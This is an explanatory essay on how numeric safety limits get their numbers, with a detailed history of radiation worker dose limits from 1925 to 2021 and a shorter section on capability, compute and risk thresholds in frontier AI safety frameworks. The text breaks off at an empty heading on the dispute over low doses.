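# How numeric safety limits are chosen, and what that predicts for AI capability thresholds

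## What a numeric safety limit is and where its number can come from

A numeric safety limit is a number that a measured quantity may not pass. For example, a radiation worker may not receive more than a set dose in a year, a new car may not emit more than a set number of grams of a pollutant per kilometre, and a bank must keep its capital above a set percentage of its assets. A threshold is a level that triggers a stated duty when crossed, such as an inspection or stronger safeguards, but does not necessarily forbid anything. Regulators like both because they do not have to argue again about how much harm is tolerable each time they assess a car or a bank. Since 2023, legislators and AI companies have also been setting thresholds for advanced AI systems.

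Evidence seldom determines a single number for a safety limit, although the units and the expert committee usually behind it make the limit look like a scientific finding. In the early 1980s a working party of Britain's Royal College of Physicians proposed weekly alcohol limits of 21 units for men and 14 for women, a unit being 8 grams. Smith (2011), a member of the group, recalled in *Battling over safe alcohol limits* that its epidemiologist had thought the evidence too poor to set any limit. The others went ahead because they judged simple advice better than none. Their limit for men comes to 24 grams a day. Smith also reported a brewing executive's figures for other countries, which put the daily limit at 20 grams in Australia and 37 in Portugal, though the Portuguese are not known to be more resistant to liver damage than Australians. The doctors knew that harm rises with drinking, but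 they had to decide for themselves where to set the limit.

### Four choices inside a limit

Setting a numeric safety limit means choosing what quantity to measure, how to test it, the number itself, and what happens when a reading crosses the limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides its air quality standards in a similar way, into indicator, averaging time, form and level. The indicator is the quantity and the level is the number. Averaging time and form together make up the test, with form being the rule that turns a series of readings into a pass or a fail. The consequence is specified elsewhere in the law. For common pollutants, according to the US National Academies, the authorities must act to bring the air within the standard.

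How a limit is tested can matter as much as the number. The January 2017 version of the EPA's *NAAQS Table* of national air standards includes a carbon monoxide limit of 9 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. Air that held 30 ppm for one hour and 2 ppm for the other seven would average 5.5 ppm and pass. The same air would fail if the 9 ppm limit applied to each hour separately.

The quantity being limited is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the harm people care about. Carbon monoxide in air, for example, is limited because of what it does to hearts and lungs. Choosing a proxy takes scientific knowledge, which isn't needed to decide which harms count. *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003) describes standard-setting as a zigzag between science and policy, and its drinking-water example starts with the policy question of how much risk to tolerate.

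### Five sources of a number

The most intuitive source is observed harm. A committee looks for the highest dose at which nobody seems to fall ill, then divides it by a safety factor, often 10 or 100, to allow for sensitive people and limited data. This puts the limit well below the doses whose risk regulators can test directly. A speech published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the EPA's interest in doses 100 or 1,000 times below the lowest one that harmed animals. The method also works only if a harmless dose exists. Ozone and fine particles appear to have none, as Coglianese and Marchant (2004) pointed out in *Shifting Sands*, so any limit above zero accepts some illness.

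Regulators can instead start from a level of risk they would accept and work back to the exposure that would produce it. This is calibration, which means calculating a number from data and a stated goal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

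The accepted risk is openly a policy choice, but the calculation is a problem because it can depend on questions that experiments cannot settle. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) uses formaldehyde as an example. Experiments can establish how many nasal tumours high doses cause in mice, but nobody could measure what low doses do to people. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for questions that can be asked of science but not answered by it, and an agency that needs an answer to such a question has to assume one.

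Partly for that reason, Congress turned to a third source, what technology can achieve, for many toxic pollutants. Regulators set the limit at the level that a plant with good available equipment can reach, so they don't first have to work out what level would be safe. Wagner estimated that by 1987 US agencies had issued fewer than 15 percent of the standards they needed under science-based laws, and that technology-based laws had on average yielded three times as many final standards in the same time. But a limit chosen this way has no fixed relation to harm, so for large sources of toxic air pollutants, US law also requires an assessment of the risk that remains once the emission limits are in force.

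These three methods can produce very different limits from the same data, as an invented example shows. Suppose a solvent causes liver disease. Among 1,000 workers who breathed it at 100 ppm over a career, 100 more fell ill than expected. At 50 ppm, there were 50 extra cases per 1,000 workers. Only 50 people worked at 20 ppm, and they had no extra cases. The best ventilation on the market keeps the air at 10 ppm.

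- Observed harm: the committee takes 20 ppm as harmless, divides by a safety factor of 10 and sets the limit at 2 ppm.
- Accepted risk: the committee draws a straight line from zero through the two large groups, which gives an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 for each ppm. It accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the limit is 0.1 ppm.
- Technology: the committee sets the limit at 10 ppm, where the same straight line implies that 1 worker in 100 will fall ill.

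The highest limit is a hundred times the lowest, even though the arithmetic behind each is correct. Looking more closely at the data would not show which limit is right. The straight line predicts one case among the 50 workers at 20 ppm, and even if the line were right, a group that small would show no cases more than a third of the time. Each method also requires a judgment. The observed-harm method gives a limit of 0.2 ppm if the safety factor is 100, and a committee willing to accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 would set the limit at 1 ppm.

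Limits can also follow what regulated parties already do. The best evidence concerns the "threshold limit values" (limits rather than thresholds, despite the name) that a US professional body, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, publishes for chemicals in workplace air. Its stated aim is to set levels at which nearly all workers can be exposed day after day without ill effect. Data were scarce when the work began in the 1940s, and according to The Synergist's *The TLV Journey*, the committee filled the gaps with the judgment of industry professionals. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) reexamined the human studies the committee had cited for its 1976 list and found usable data on 158 groups of people. Of those exposed at or below the limit, 17 percent had suffered ill effects; for the 1986 list the figure was 14 percent. The number of people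 harmed was almost unrelated to how far the exposure was above or below the limit in the 1976 data (r² = 0.005), but the limits did correlate with the exposures measured in the studies (r² = 0.26).

Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had set its limits at levels industry seemed able to achieve. The correlation with measured exposures does not prove this on its own, since a limit based honestly on a set of studies would also fall near the exposures studied. The finding that one worker in six was affected is harder to reconcile with a promise to protect nearly all workers.

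The last source is bargaining between parties the limit affects differently. Workers breathe the solvent, owners pay for the fans, and a competitor that already has newer fans may favor a strict rule. The number is one that enough of them will accept. Negotiators can trade across all four choices, so a strict number may come with a lenient test or a distant start date. Sometimes the bargain changes the method for setting limits. Wagner notes that a court settlement moved the control of toxic water pollutants in the United States from a scientific basis to a technological one. Bargaining matters most where no single authority can impose an answer, as in 1988, when governments with their own banks to protect agreed on a common capital ratio.

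Most limits mix these sources. A committee may calculate a range from accepted risk, choose a number within it based on what factories can achieve, and then move that number slightly toward what the most vocal objectors want.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The first appeared in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had one by mid-2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. Three kinds of threshold are in use or under discussion. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations, above which legal duties apply. A capability threshold is a described level of ability, such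 as giving clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen, at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a maximum acceptable probability or expected amount of harm, such as aviation's one in a billion.

Koessler and colleagues treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a very imperfect one. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure and risk the hardest. A developer can count operations before training ends, while estimates of risk remain unreliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, partly because better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as a compromise between compute and risk thresholds, and as the most common type in company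 frameworks.

The compromise leaves out some of what older safety-critical industries consider. Their criteria combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that a capability threshold mostly captures whether harm is possible and often neglects outside factors, such as who is trying to cause it.

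Most capability thresholds are also stated in words rather than numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the companies' wording on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold depends on whether a model gives "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline. The threshold gives no figure for "sufficient" or "severe". Some frameworks include figures for harm, but these may have little effect on the thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down because its capability thresholds are not explicitly linked to that definition.

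A threshold stated in words still needs a number, because someone has to decide what test score counts as crossing it. Companies often use private tests for this. For AI that automates AI research, the number can be a rate of progress, and Anterola and colleagues propose asking whether a model breaks the existing trend. Laws set thresholds in amounts of compute. A verbal threshold makes public what is being measured and what happens when the threshold is crossed, but it can leave the company to choose the test and the number later, in private.

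Experts disagree about whether AI should have risk thresholds like those in aviation. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a meeting during the AI Action Summit at which some experts objected that AI systems change constantly and have little accident history to calculate from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide a value judgment.

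### How to tell where a number came from

The published justification for a limit is often a poor guide to how the number was chosen, because some justifications hold up better in court than others. US agencies must state the basis for their rules, and courts demand careful reasoning. Wagner argues that agencies respond with a "science charade", exaggerating the role of science to avoid accountability for their policy choices. Coglianese and Marchant make the same charge about the EPA's 1997 limits for ozone and fine particles, which the agency defended as a matter of science while its positions shifted from one decision to the next. Marchant was not a neutral observer, since he had earlier represented the truckers' association that sued over those limits. But the incentive he and Coglianese describe is real. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets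 these standards, so an official who was swayed by costs would have had good reason to leave that out and may have written the justification after choosing the number, in order to survive a lawsuit.

Minutes and archives are better evidence, since they can show which numbers people proposed and who objected before anyone knew the outcome. Official impact studies estimate what each candidate number would cost and whom it would hurt, which shows what the officials thought they were choosing between. One can also reread the studies a committee cited, as Roach and Rappaport did. The 1976 limit for allyl alcohol, an irritant, was 2 ppm, supposedly low enough to spare most people irritation. But in a study the committee had cited, two of six volunteers reported slight nose irritation at 0.78 ppm.

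Accounts from people who helped set a limit are the most vivid evidence of how it was chosen, but they need the most checking. Smith became briefly notorious for telling a journalist that the alcohol limits were "plucked out of the air", but his longer account describes a deliberate choice based on poor evidence. The college openly acknowledged in its 1987 report that there was "insufficient evidence" for confident statements about safe drinking, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *A brief history of the UK's low risk drinking guidelines* (2020). The same history traces the numbers to earlier Health Education Council guidelines, which Smith does not mention.

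The six-foot distancing rule of the Covid-19 pandemic also calls for care. Anthony Fauci, a leading US government scientist at the time, later told a congressional panel that the distance "sort of just appeared", and a House Oversight Committee (2024) staff memo quoted this against him. He then explained that he had meant there were no controlled trials comparing distances (Advisory Board, 2024). Cercone (2024) checked the transcript and found no admission that he had invented the rule. It came from a different agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Fauci's failure to recall a discussion is weak evidence that nobody there had one.

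## Radiation limits from 1925 to 1958: from no visible injury to a yearly cap

Doctors began using X-rays soon after Roentgen discovered them in 1895. They had no instrument to measure the dose, so they judged the strength of a tube by holding a hand in the beam and seeing how red the skin became. Some of them lost fingers. The first numeric limit, from 1902, came to about 10 rad a day. (The rad, the rem and the roentgen measure different things, but for X-rays the three are nearly equal.) It was based on what people could easily detect, not on biology, since it was roughly the smallest dose that would visibly fog a photographic plate. By 1958 the limit for radiation workers averaged 5 rem a year, which the 1902 limit would have allowed in half a day.

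### Mutscheller's calculation

Arthur Mutscheller made the first serious attempt to base a radiation limit on what happened to people. He presented it to the American Roentgen Ray Society in September 1924 and published it the next year. He was looking for a "tolerance dose", a dose the body could take indefinitely without harm. His unit was the erythema dose, the amount of radiation that reddens the skin.

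1. He examined physicians and technicians who worked in shielded rooms.
2. He estimated their doses from the current and voltage of the X-ray tube, the filtering of the beam, their distance from the tube and the time they spent near it. They had received about a tenth of an erythema dose per month.
3. None of them showed any sign of radiation injury, so he took that dose to be acceptable.
4. He divided it by a safety factor of ten, which gave a limit of one hundredth of an erythema dose per month.

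Mutscheller could not have stated this in roentgens, because radiologists did not agree on that unit until 1928. The conversion depends on how many roentgens redden the skin, and a common figure is 600. One hundredth of that is 6 roentgens a month, or 0.2 a day over 30 days. An erythema dose of 500 roentgens gives 0.17 a day. Counting only 22 working days in the month raises the two results to 0.27 and 0.23. All of these are near 0.2, but the erythema dose was a loose measure. One definition was the dose that faintly reddened or bronzed the skin of 80 percent of patients within ten to twenty days, while another referred to a pronounced reddening in a young blonde.

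The third step is the weakest. Animal experiments had shown by 1903 that X-rays could cause cancer, but leukaemia can take up to 25 years to appear after exposure, and solid tumours take 25 to 40. X-rays had been in use for less than 30 years in 1924, so even if Mutscheller's workers were going to develop tumours, few of them could have done so by the time he examined them. He had shown only that their doses caused no early, visible injury. The safety factor of ten was meant to cover any other injury, but he had no data from which to calculate it.

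The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert used a similar method in 1925 and reached about the same limit. The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence for the limit than it seems, because both methods had the same blind spot.

### Two committees and two numbers

Lauriston Taylor, a leading physicist in radiation protection for decades, recalled in the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981) that radiologists' turn to controlling radiation was "almost an act of desperation", because they feared they would otherwise have to give up X-rays altogether. In 1928 an international congress of radiologists in Stockholm set up the body now called the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), with six members. Its first recommendations, taken almost unchanged from a British committee, limited working hours but not dose. According to *X-Ray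 and Radium Protection*, which reprinted them, full-time workers were to work no more than seven hours a day and five days a week, and to spend their days off outdoors as far as possible.

The new commission asked each country to organise a national group. Taylor, the US representative, formed an American advisory committee in 1929, which later became the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP). Its members came mostly from the radiological societies, but makers of X-ray equipment elected two of the eleven who served in 1934. The national and international bodies also shared members, so when they later agreed, they had not reached their conclusions independently. In *Lauriston Taylor*, Dimitrokali and Rentetzi (2025) describe the field he helped to build as a diplomatic enterprise as well as a scientific one.

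In 1934 the international commission agreed on a tolerance dose of 0.2 roentgen a day, in line with Mutscheller's estimate. The American limit, published the same year, was 0.1 roentgen a day. It appeared in the Bureau of Standards' *Radium Protection for Amounts up to 300 Milligrams* (1934), dated 17 March, which gave that dose as safe for the whole body and 5 roentgens a day as tolerable for the fingers, and warned readers not to rely too much on either figure. The American limit is often dated to 1936, and the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) describes it as a reduction of the international limit made in that year. The later date probably comes from the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (1936), which repeated the 0.1, called it "provisional" and advised generous safety factors on top.

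Most of the factor of two between the limits comes from where the radiation was measured. The international limit applied at the surface of the body, where a meter also picks up radiation scattered back out of the tissue. Americans measured in open air with no body present, which gives a lower reading for the same beam. In 1950 the ICRP equated 0.5 roentgen at the surface with 0.3 in air. At that ratio, 0.2 at the surface is 0.12 in air, and rounding down gives 0.1. This reconstruction is rough because the ratio varies with the energy of the rays, but it leaves little of the difference to be explained by disagreement about safety.

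The committee later supported its limit by noting, in the National Bureau of Standards' *Radium Protection* (1938), that technicians at Memorial Hospital in New York had worked for years at about 0.1 roentgen a day, apparently safely. Gioacchino Failla, the hospital's physicist, sat on the committee. The evidence was the same kind that Mutscheller had used and had the same weakness, and here the limit equalled the exposure that a well-run workplace already had. The committee also conceded in the handbook that the effects of long exposure to low doses were "not well known".

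A separate limit for radium inside the body had better evidence behind it, because some people had been visibly harmed. Workers who painted watch dials with luminous paint had swallowed radium, and many had died. Researchers followed 27 people with radium in their bodies for about a decade and found harm only in those who retained 1 microgram or more. In 1941 the American committee divided that amount by ten and set the limit at 0.1 microgram. Its members also agreed that they would be comfortable if their own children carried that amount. Later studies found no radium-related tumours below the limit, but they did find signs of injury from about 0.2 microgram upwards, so the actual safety factor was about two rather than ten.

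### The cut to 0.3 roentgen a week

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used the limit of 0.1 roentgen a day throughout the war. After the war, far more people were going to work with radiation, and the American committee added members from the armed forces, the Public Health Service and the new Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 it completed a report that lowered the limit to 0.3 roentgen a week. An X-ray shielding handbook held by NIST, the Bureau's successor, applied the new limit to a 48-hour week. Six days at the old limit came to 0.6 roentgen, so the committee had halved the limit, from about 30 roentgens a year to 15.

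American, British and Canadian experts discussed the figure at Chalk River, Ontario, in 1949. In 1950 the ICRP adopted the American definition of a permissible dose with only editorial changes, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. The American committee waited until 1954 to publish its full report because it wanted to try the new approach on scientists and technical specialists first.

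According to an account from within the American committee, its members lowered the limit because more people would be exposed to more kinds of radiation, and because employers could halve doses without unreasonable cost. By the same account, they had no new evidence that radiation was more harmful than they had thought, and no evidence of injury at the old limit. Wartime research, which had produced more radiation biology in a few years than the previous two or three decades, had broadly supported the old limit.

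The ICRP's published reasons from the time partly contradict this. *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (National Bureau of Standards, 1950) cites the growing number of hazards, but also cites biological research that had drawn attention to cancer and inherited damage and provided more information about permissible doses. The commission judged the old international limit, by then expressed as 1 roentgen a week, to be very close to the dose at which harm probably began. It was particularly concerned about high-energy rays, which had become more common. These penetrate further, so a given reading at the skin can mean a larger dose to the bone marrow, where blood cells form.

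The American account is therefore right that nobody had found workers injured at the old limit, but it is wrong if it means that nothing new had been learned, because the experts had changed their estimate of how much margin the old limit left. Their research does not explain why they cut the limit by half rather than by a third or by nine tenths. The commission called much of its evidence unsatisfactory and did not derive the new number from it. Ease of compliance better explains the size of the cut, although this explanation comes from recollection and the commission did not mention it. The commission also urged employers to reduce all exposures to the lowest possible level, which suggests that it did not fully trust its own number.

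### Five rem a year

Between 1949 and 1958, the experts stopped presenting the limit as a harmless dose. The Institute of Medicine dates the formal change to 1954, when the NCRP replaced "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" and accepted the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is safe. If every dose carries some risk, the absence of injured workers no longer shows that a limit is low enough.

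People worried most about inherited damage. Experiments on fruit flies and mammals had shown that large doses of radiation cause genetic changes. An early analysis of children born to survivors of the atomic bombs also seemed to show an altered ratio of boys to girls, which would have been a sign of genetic changes in humans. Later analyses showed the finding was mistaken, but by then it had helped make genetics the main concern. Limits now had to account for whole populations as well as individual workers, because a dose too small to matter to one worker could matter if millions of people received it and passed the effects on.

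Fallout from nuclear tests made this a public issue. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and alarm about fallout led the US National Academy of Sciences to study the biological effects of radiation. Its geneticists, who reported in June 1956, treated genetic harm as proportional to dose. They recommended that the average person's reproductive organs receive no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources by age 30. They also recommended a maximum of 50 roentgens for any individual by that age.

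The American committee announced its new limit seven months later, in January 1957, and refined it in the NCRP's *Maximum Permissible Radiation Exposures to Man* of April 1958. A worker's total dose could not exceed 5 rem for each year past the age of 18:

maximum total dose = 5 × (age − 18) rem

A 30-year-old worker could thus have received a total of 60 rem, close to the Academy's 50, and a 65-year-old could have received 235. The limit was an average of 5 rem a year over a career, though people usually call it a yearly limit. A second rule allowed 3 rem in any 13 weeks, so someone with a low past total and good records could receive 12 rem in one year. Only workers without individual dose tracking had a strict yearly cap of 5 rem. For people outside a site's controlled areas, the committee set a limit of 0.5 rem a year, mainly to keep the whole population's average dose low.

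The NCRP wrote that the change was "not the result of positive evidence of damage" at the earlier limits. It wanted to follow "the trends of scientific opinion" and expected a large increase in the use of radiation. It did not explain why it had chosen 5. It also gave existing installations up to five years from January 1957 to comply, because it judged the risk from delay to be very small if not negligible. This considerable concession to convenience fits a change that the NCRP regarded as prudent but not urgent.

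How much public pressure changed the limit is harder to establish. The NCRP did not mention fallout, and expert opinion was already changing before the Academy's report, since the ICRP had revised its own recommendations two months earlier, in April 1956. The link to genetics is better documented. When the US government issued its own guides in 1960, the Federal Register notice gave population genetics as the reason for an average of 5 rem to the reproductive organs over 30 years. Fallout probably mattered mostly because it drew attention to geneticists' views and made it awkward for a committee to leave its limit unchanged.

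The table's limits for workers apply to the whole body. The yearly figures are approximate, and the second is a reading at the body's surface.

| Date | Limit | Per year | Stated reason | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925, Mutscheller | 1/100 of an erythema dose a month | 70 roentgens | No visible injury at ten times this dose | Observation of workers in shielded rooms |
| 1934, international | 0.2 roentgen a day, at the body's surface | 60 roentgens | A dose that workers could tolerate, in line with Mutscheller's estimate | None on injury, but a standard unit of measurement |
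| 1934, US | 0.1 roentgen a day, in air | 30 roentgens | Safe on "present knowledge" | None at first; hospital experience cited in 1938 |
| 1949, US; 1950, international | 0.3 roentgen a week, in air | 15 roentgens | US: more people exposed, and compliance was feasible. International: the old limit left too little margin | Research on cancer and genetics; no injuries found at the old limit |
| 1957–58, US | 5 rem for each year past age 18 | 5 rem on average, 12 at most | Trends in scientific opinion and expected growth in use | Genetic experiments on animals; no evidence of damage at the old limit |

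## Radiation limits since 1959: choosing a number when no dose is assumed safe

American radiation workers still have a limit of 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year. Most other countries have cut theirs to an average of 20 millisieverts a year. In 1958, nobody had derived the 5 rem figure from a calculation. Since then, experts have estimated how many workers might die from radiation exposure under such a limit, and they have had to decide how many deaths they would accept.

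### Why the model leaves a choice

Under the linear no-threshold model, a person's extra risk of fatal cancer is the dose multiplied by a constant:

extra risk = risk per sievert × dose

At 5 percent per sievert, for example, a dose of 100 millisieverts adds a risk of 1 in 200, and 1 millisievert adds 1 in 20,000. A committee that accepts the model cannot look for a harmless dose, as Mutscheller did, so it has to calculate the limit from a risk it chooses to accept:

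limit = accepted risk ÷ risk per sievert

The model applies only to cancer and inherited damage, where a larger dose makes harm more likely. Injuries such as skin burns get worse as the dose rises and probably do not occur below some level, so committees still set limits for them below that level.

According to the Institute of Medicine, experts' transition to the straight-line model began in 1954 and ended in 1972. In 1958 a United Nations committee estimated leukaemia risks both with and without assuming a harmless dose, and considered the two models equally valid. The next year, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences objected that there was considerable experimental evidence against a straight line. In 1960 the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the US president, treated the line as an upper bound on the risk. Another Academy committee used the model in 1972 to estimate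 cancer deaths at low doses, although no experiments had confirmed it at those doses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the model in 1991 "as a policy matter" because it had no convincing evidence of a harmless dose.

The evidence is hard to get because cancer is so common. About 20 percent of Americans can expect to die of a solid cancer, meaning any cancer other than those of the blood. Suppose researchers compare people who each received 10 millisieverts with people who received none, and the true risk is 5 percent per sievert. Cancer would kill 2,000 out of 10,000 unexposed people, compared with 2,005 out of 10,000 exposed people. To distinguish that difference from chance, the researchers would have to follow roughly 5 million people in each group until they had all died. At a dose of 1 sievert, about 500 in each group would be enough.

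### As low as reasonably achievable

If every dose carries some risk, an employer who keeps workers just under the limit may still expose them to risks that would be cheap to avoid. The ICRP therefore added a second duty in 1959, to keep doses "as low as practicable". The Federal Radiation Council's *Background Material for the Development of Radiation Protection Standards* (1960) has a similar instruction to make every effort to keep doses as far below its guides as practicable. US regulators wrote the duty into their rules for nuclear plants in 1972. The wording later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA.

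"Reasonably" has a definite meaning in the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, known as Publication 26. An employer should add protection until the cost of removing one more unit of dose equals the value of the harm avoided. The dose here is the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's doses. If X is the cost of protection, Y the cost of the harm and S the collective dose, the best level of protection is where

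dX/dS = −dY/dS

For instance, suppose a regulator values the removal of 1 person-sievert at $500,000. A shield that costs $20,000 and removes 0.2 person-sieverts is worth buying, because it avoids $100,000 of harm. If a second $20,000 shield would remove only another 0.01 person-sieverts, it would avoid $5,000 of harm and not be worth buying. These decisions depend on the dollar value assigned to a person-sievert. The ICRP pointed to several published estimates of that value without choosing one.

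The ICRP kept individual limits as well, because a cost-benefit calculation can favour a practice that puts most of the risk on a few workers. But it no longer wanted people to see the limit as "a dividing line between safety and danger". It thought a slight breach of a worker's limit mattered mainly as a sign that the employer had lost control of exposures.

### The 1977 calculation

Publication 26 was also the first set of ICRP recommendations to justify the workers' limit by comparing risks numerically. The commission put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1 in 100 per sievert, averaged over both sexes and all ages. To this it added about 4 in 1,000 per sievert for serious inherited disease in the next two generations. To decide what was acceptable, it looked at industries with a reputation for safety, where no more than about 1 worker in 10,000 died from the job each year.

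A worker who received the full 50 millisieverts would incur a fatal cancer risk of

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000 for each year of work. This is five times the rate in the safe industries. The commission's answer was that hardly anyone received the full dose. Where employers followed its system, the average was about a tenth of the limit. At 5 millisieverts the yearly risk is 1 in 20,000, comfortably within the range of a safe industry. The commission kept the 50.

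The comparison tests only the average dose, so any limit would pass, even 100 or 200 millisieverts, as long as the average stayed below 10. There is still a reasonable case for comparing averages. The death rate of a safe industry is also an average, covering people who work on ladders and people who work at desks. And cancer tends to kill decades after the exposure, so it shortens life by less than a fatal accident does.

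The commission started from the existing limits and asked whether they needed to change. It noted that they had been in effect for over 20 years, that many countries had written them into law and that nothing showed they had failed to protect people. If it had started from a risk of 1 in 10,000 and applied it to the most exposed worker, it would have arrived at 10 millisieverts a year, or about 7 if it had also counted inherited disease. According to the preface to the Japanese edition of the ICRP report, the figure of 5 rem stayed the same while its meaning changed greatly.

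So the commission used the calculation to defend a limit that already existed, though the limit could have failed the test. If average doses had been 20 millisieverts, the average worker's risk would have been twice that of the safe industries, and the commission would have had to lower the limit or find a different argument. The NRC goes further and describes the limits in the 1991 US rules, which largely follow Publication 26, as derived from a better understanding of risk. But the 5 rem limit, at least, came before the risk calculation.

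The commission did tighten the rules for applying the number. It dropped the 1950s formula that let older workers draw on unused dose from earlier years, so 50 millisieverts became the most any worker could normally receive in a year. It also began to add up the risks to different organs, whereas previously it had counted only the organ judged most critical.

### The cut to 20 millisieverts

By 1990 the estimate of 1 in 100 per sievert was out of date. It relied heavily on evidence from survivors of the atomic bombs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that evidence had since changed in two ways.

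One was the dose, which physicists had to reconstruct for each survivor from the bomb's output, the distance and the shielding, because nobody in the two cities had worn a dosimeter. A new American and Japanese reconstruction, finished in 1986, sharply cut the estimated neutron dose at Hiroshima. If less radiation had caused the same number of cancers, each unit of radiation must have been more dangerous.

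The other was that people who had been children in 1945 were reaching the ages at which cancer is common, and their extra cancers were increasing along with the normal rate. Earlier forecasts had mostly added a fixed number of deaths for each year after exposure. Newer ones multiplied the normal cancer rate, which rises steeply in old age, so they predicted many more deaths late in life. In 1990, a US National Academies committee raised its risk estimates threefold for solid tumours and fourfold for leukaemia, according to the Institute of Medicine.

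The ICRP estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 5 percent per sievert for the whole population and 4 percent for workers, who include no children. It halved the risk derived from the bomb survivors to get both figures, because it judged that small doses spread over years do less harm than one large dose. The evidence for some reduction was fairly good, but the choice of a factor of exactly two was a judgment, and it affected the estimated risk as much as doubling or halving the limit would have.

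In its 1990 recommendations, known as Publication 60, the ICRP compared several possible limits, which it had not done in 1977. For each one, it worked out what would happen to someone who received that dose every year from age 18 to 65.

| Dose each year | Total over a working life | Chance of dying from the radiation | Average loss of life expectancy at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 millisieverts | 0.5 sieverts | 1.8% | 0.2 years |
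| 20 millisieverts | 1.0 sieverts | 3.6% | 0.5 years |
| 30 millisieverts | 1.4 sieverts | 5.3% | 0.7 years |
| 50 millisieverts | 2.4 sieverts | 8.6% | 1.1 years |
| 50 millisieverts, using the 1977 risk estimate | 2.4 sieverts | 2.9% | 0.3 years |

The commission judged that 50 millisieverts a year was probably too high, because a more than 8 percent chance of dying from one's job would seem excessive in a modern occupation. It decided that a worker's total dose should stay below about 1 sievert, which works out at 20 millisieverts a year. It recommended a limit of 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. Keeping the old limit as a single-year maximum helped employers whose staff received most of their dose during occasional repairs.

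The risks in the table rise smoothly, and no row marks the point where they become unacceptable, so a committee with the same figures could have chosen 10 or 30 millisieverts. The last row gives one clue to the choice. In 1977 the commission had tolerated a lifetime risk of 2.9 percent for a worker who was always at the limit, and a limit of 20 millisieverts brought the new estimate back to roughly that level. Matching it exactly would have required a limit of about 16. The commission was probably adjusting the limit to keep a risk it had already accepted, and probably preferred round figures, though Publication 60 does not present the decision this way.

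The ICRP's next full set of recommendations, Publication 103 of 2007, kept the limits even though the estimated harm per sievert to workers had fallen by about a quarter. The estimate fell partly because inherited damage now looked much rarer. A draft of the publication noted that nearly all countries had written the 1990 limits into their laws. The ICRP had changed the limits after an earlier threefold rise in the risk estimate. It may have kept them this time because it was cautious about raising a limit, or because it didn't want so many countries to have to rewrite their laws for a small change.

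### Why the United States kept 50

The NRC was finishing its own revision when Publication 60 came out. It had worked on the new rules through the 1980s, basing them mainly on the ICRP's 1977 recommendations. It adopted the ICRP's lower limit for members of the public, 1 millisievert a year, because the ICRP had announced that change in 1985. It kept the limit for workers at 50 millisieverts a year, which it now attributes to its "regulatory experience". In the 1991 rule, the agency reasoned that a cut was not urgent because ALARA already kept average doses well below both the American limit and the new international one.

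The same argument had kept the limit at 50 millisieverts a year in 1977, but it had since become weaker. At 4 percent per sievert, an average dose of 5 millisieverts a year carries a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the rate that the ICRP had associated with safe industries. The average dose had to be 2.5 millisieverts or less for the risk to be no higher than that rate. Still, if few workers received doses near 50 millisieverts, a lower limit would have prevented few cancers, and it would have imposed costs on the employers of those who did.

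NRC staff tried again after 2007. In 2012 they asked the commissioners for permission to prepare a case for lowering the workers' limit. The commissioners refused, but allowed work on newer methods of calculating doses. When the agency asked for public views in 2014, it received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most commenters opposed the revision, largely because they doubted that the safety benefits would justify the cost. The NRC dropped the project in 2016.

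In 2015 three petitioners pushed in the other direction, asking the NRC to abandon the linear no-threshold model, remove ALARA and raise the workers' limit to 100 millisieverts. They argued that low doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. The agency rejected the petitions in 2021 and left the limit unchanged, because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no major scientific advisory body that supported it as a basis for regulation.

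### The dispute over low doses

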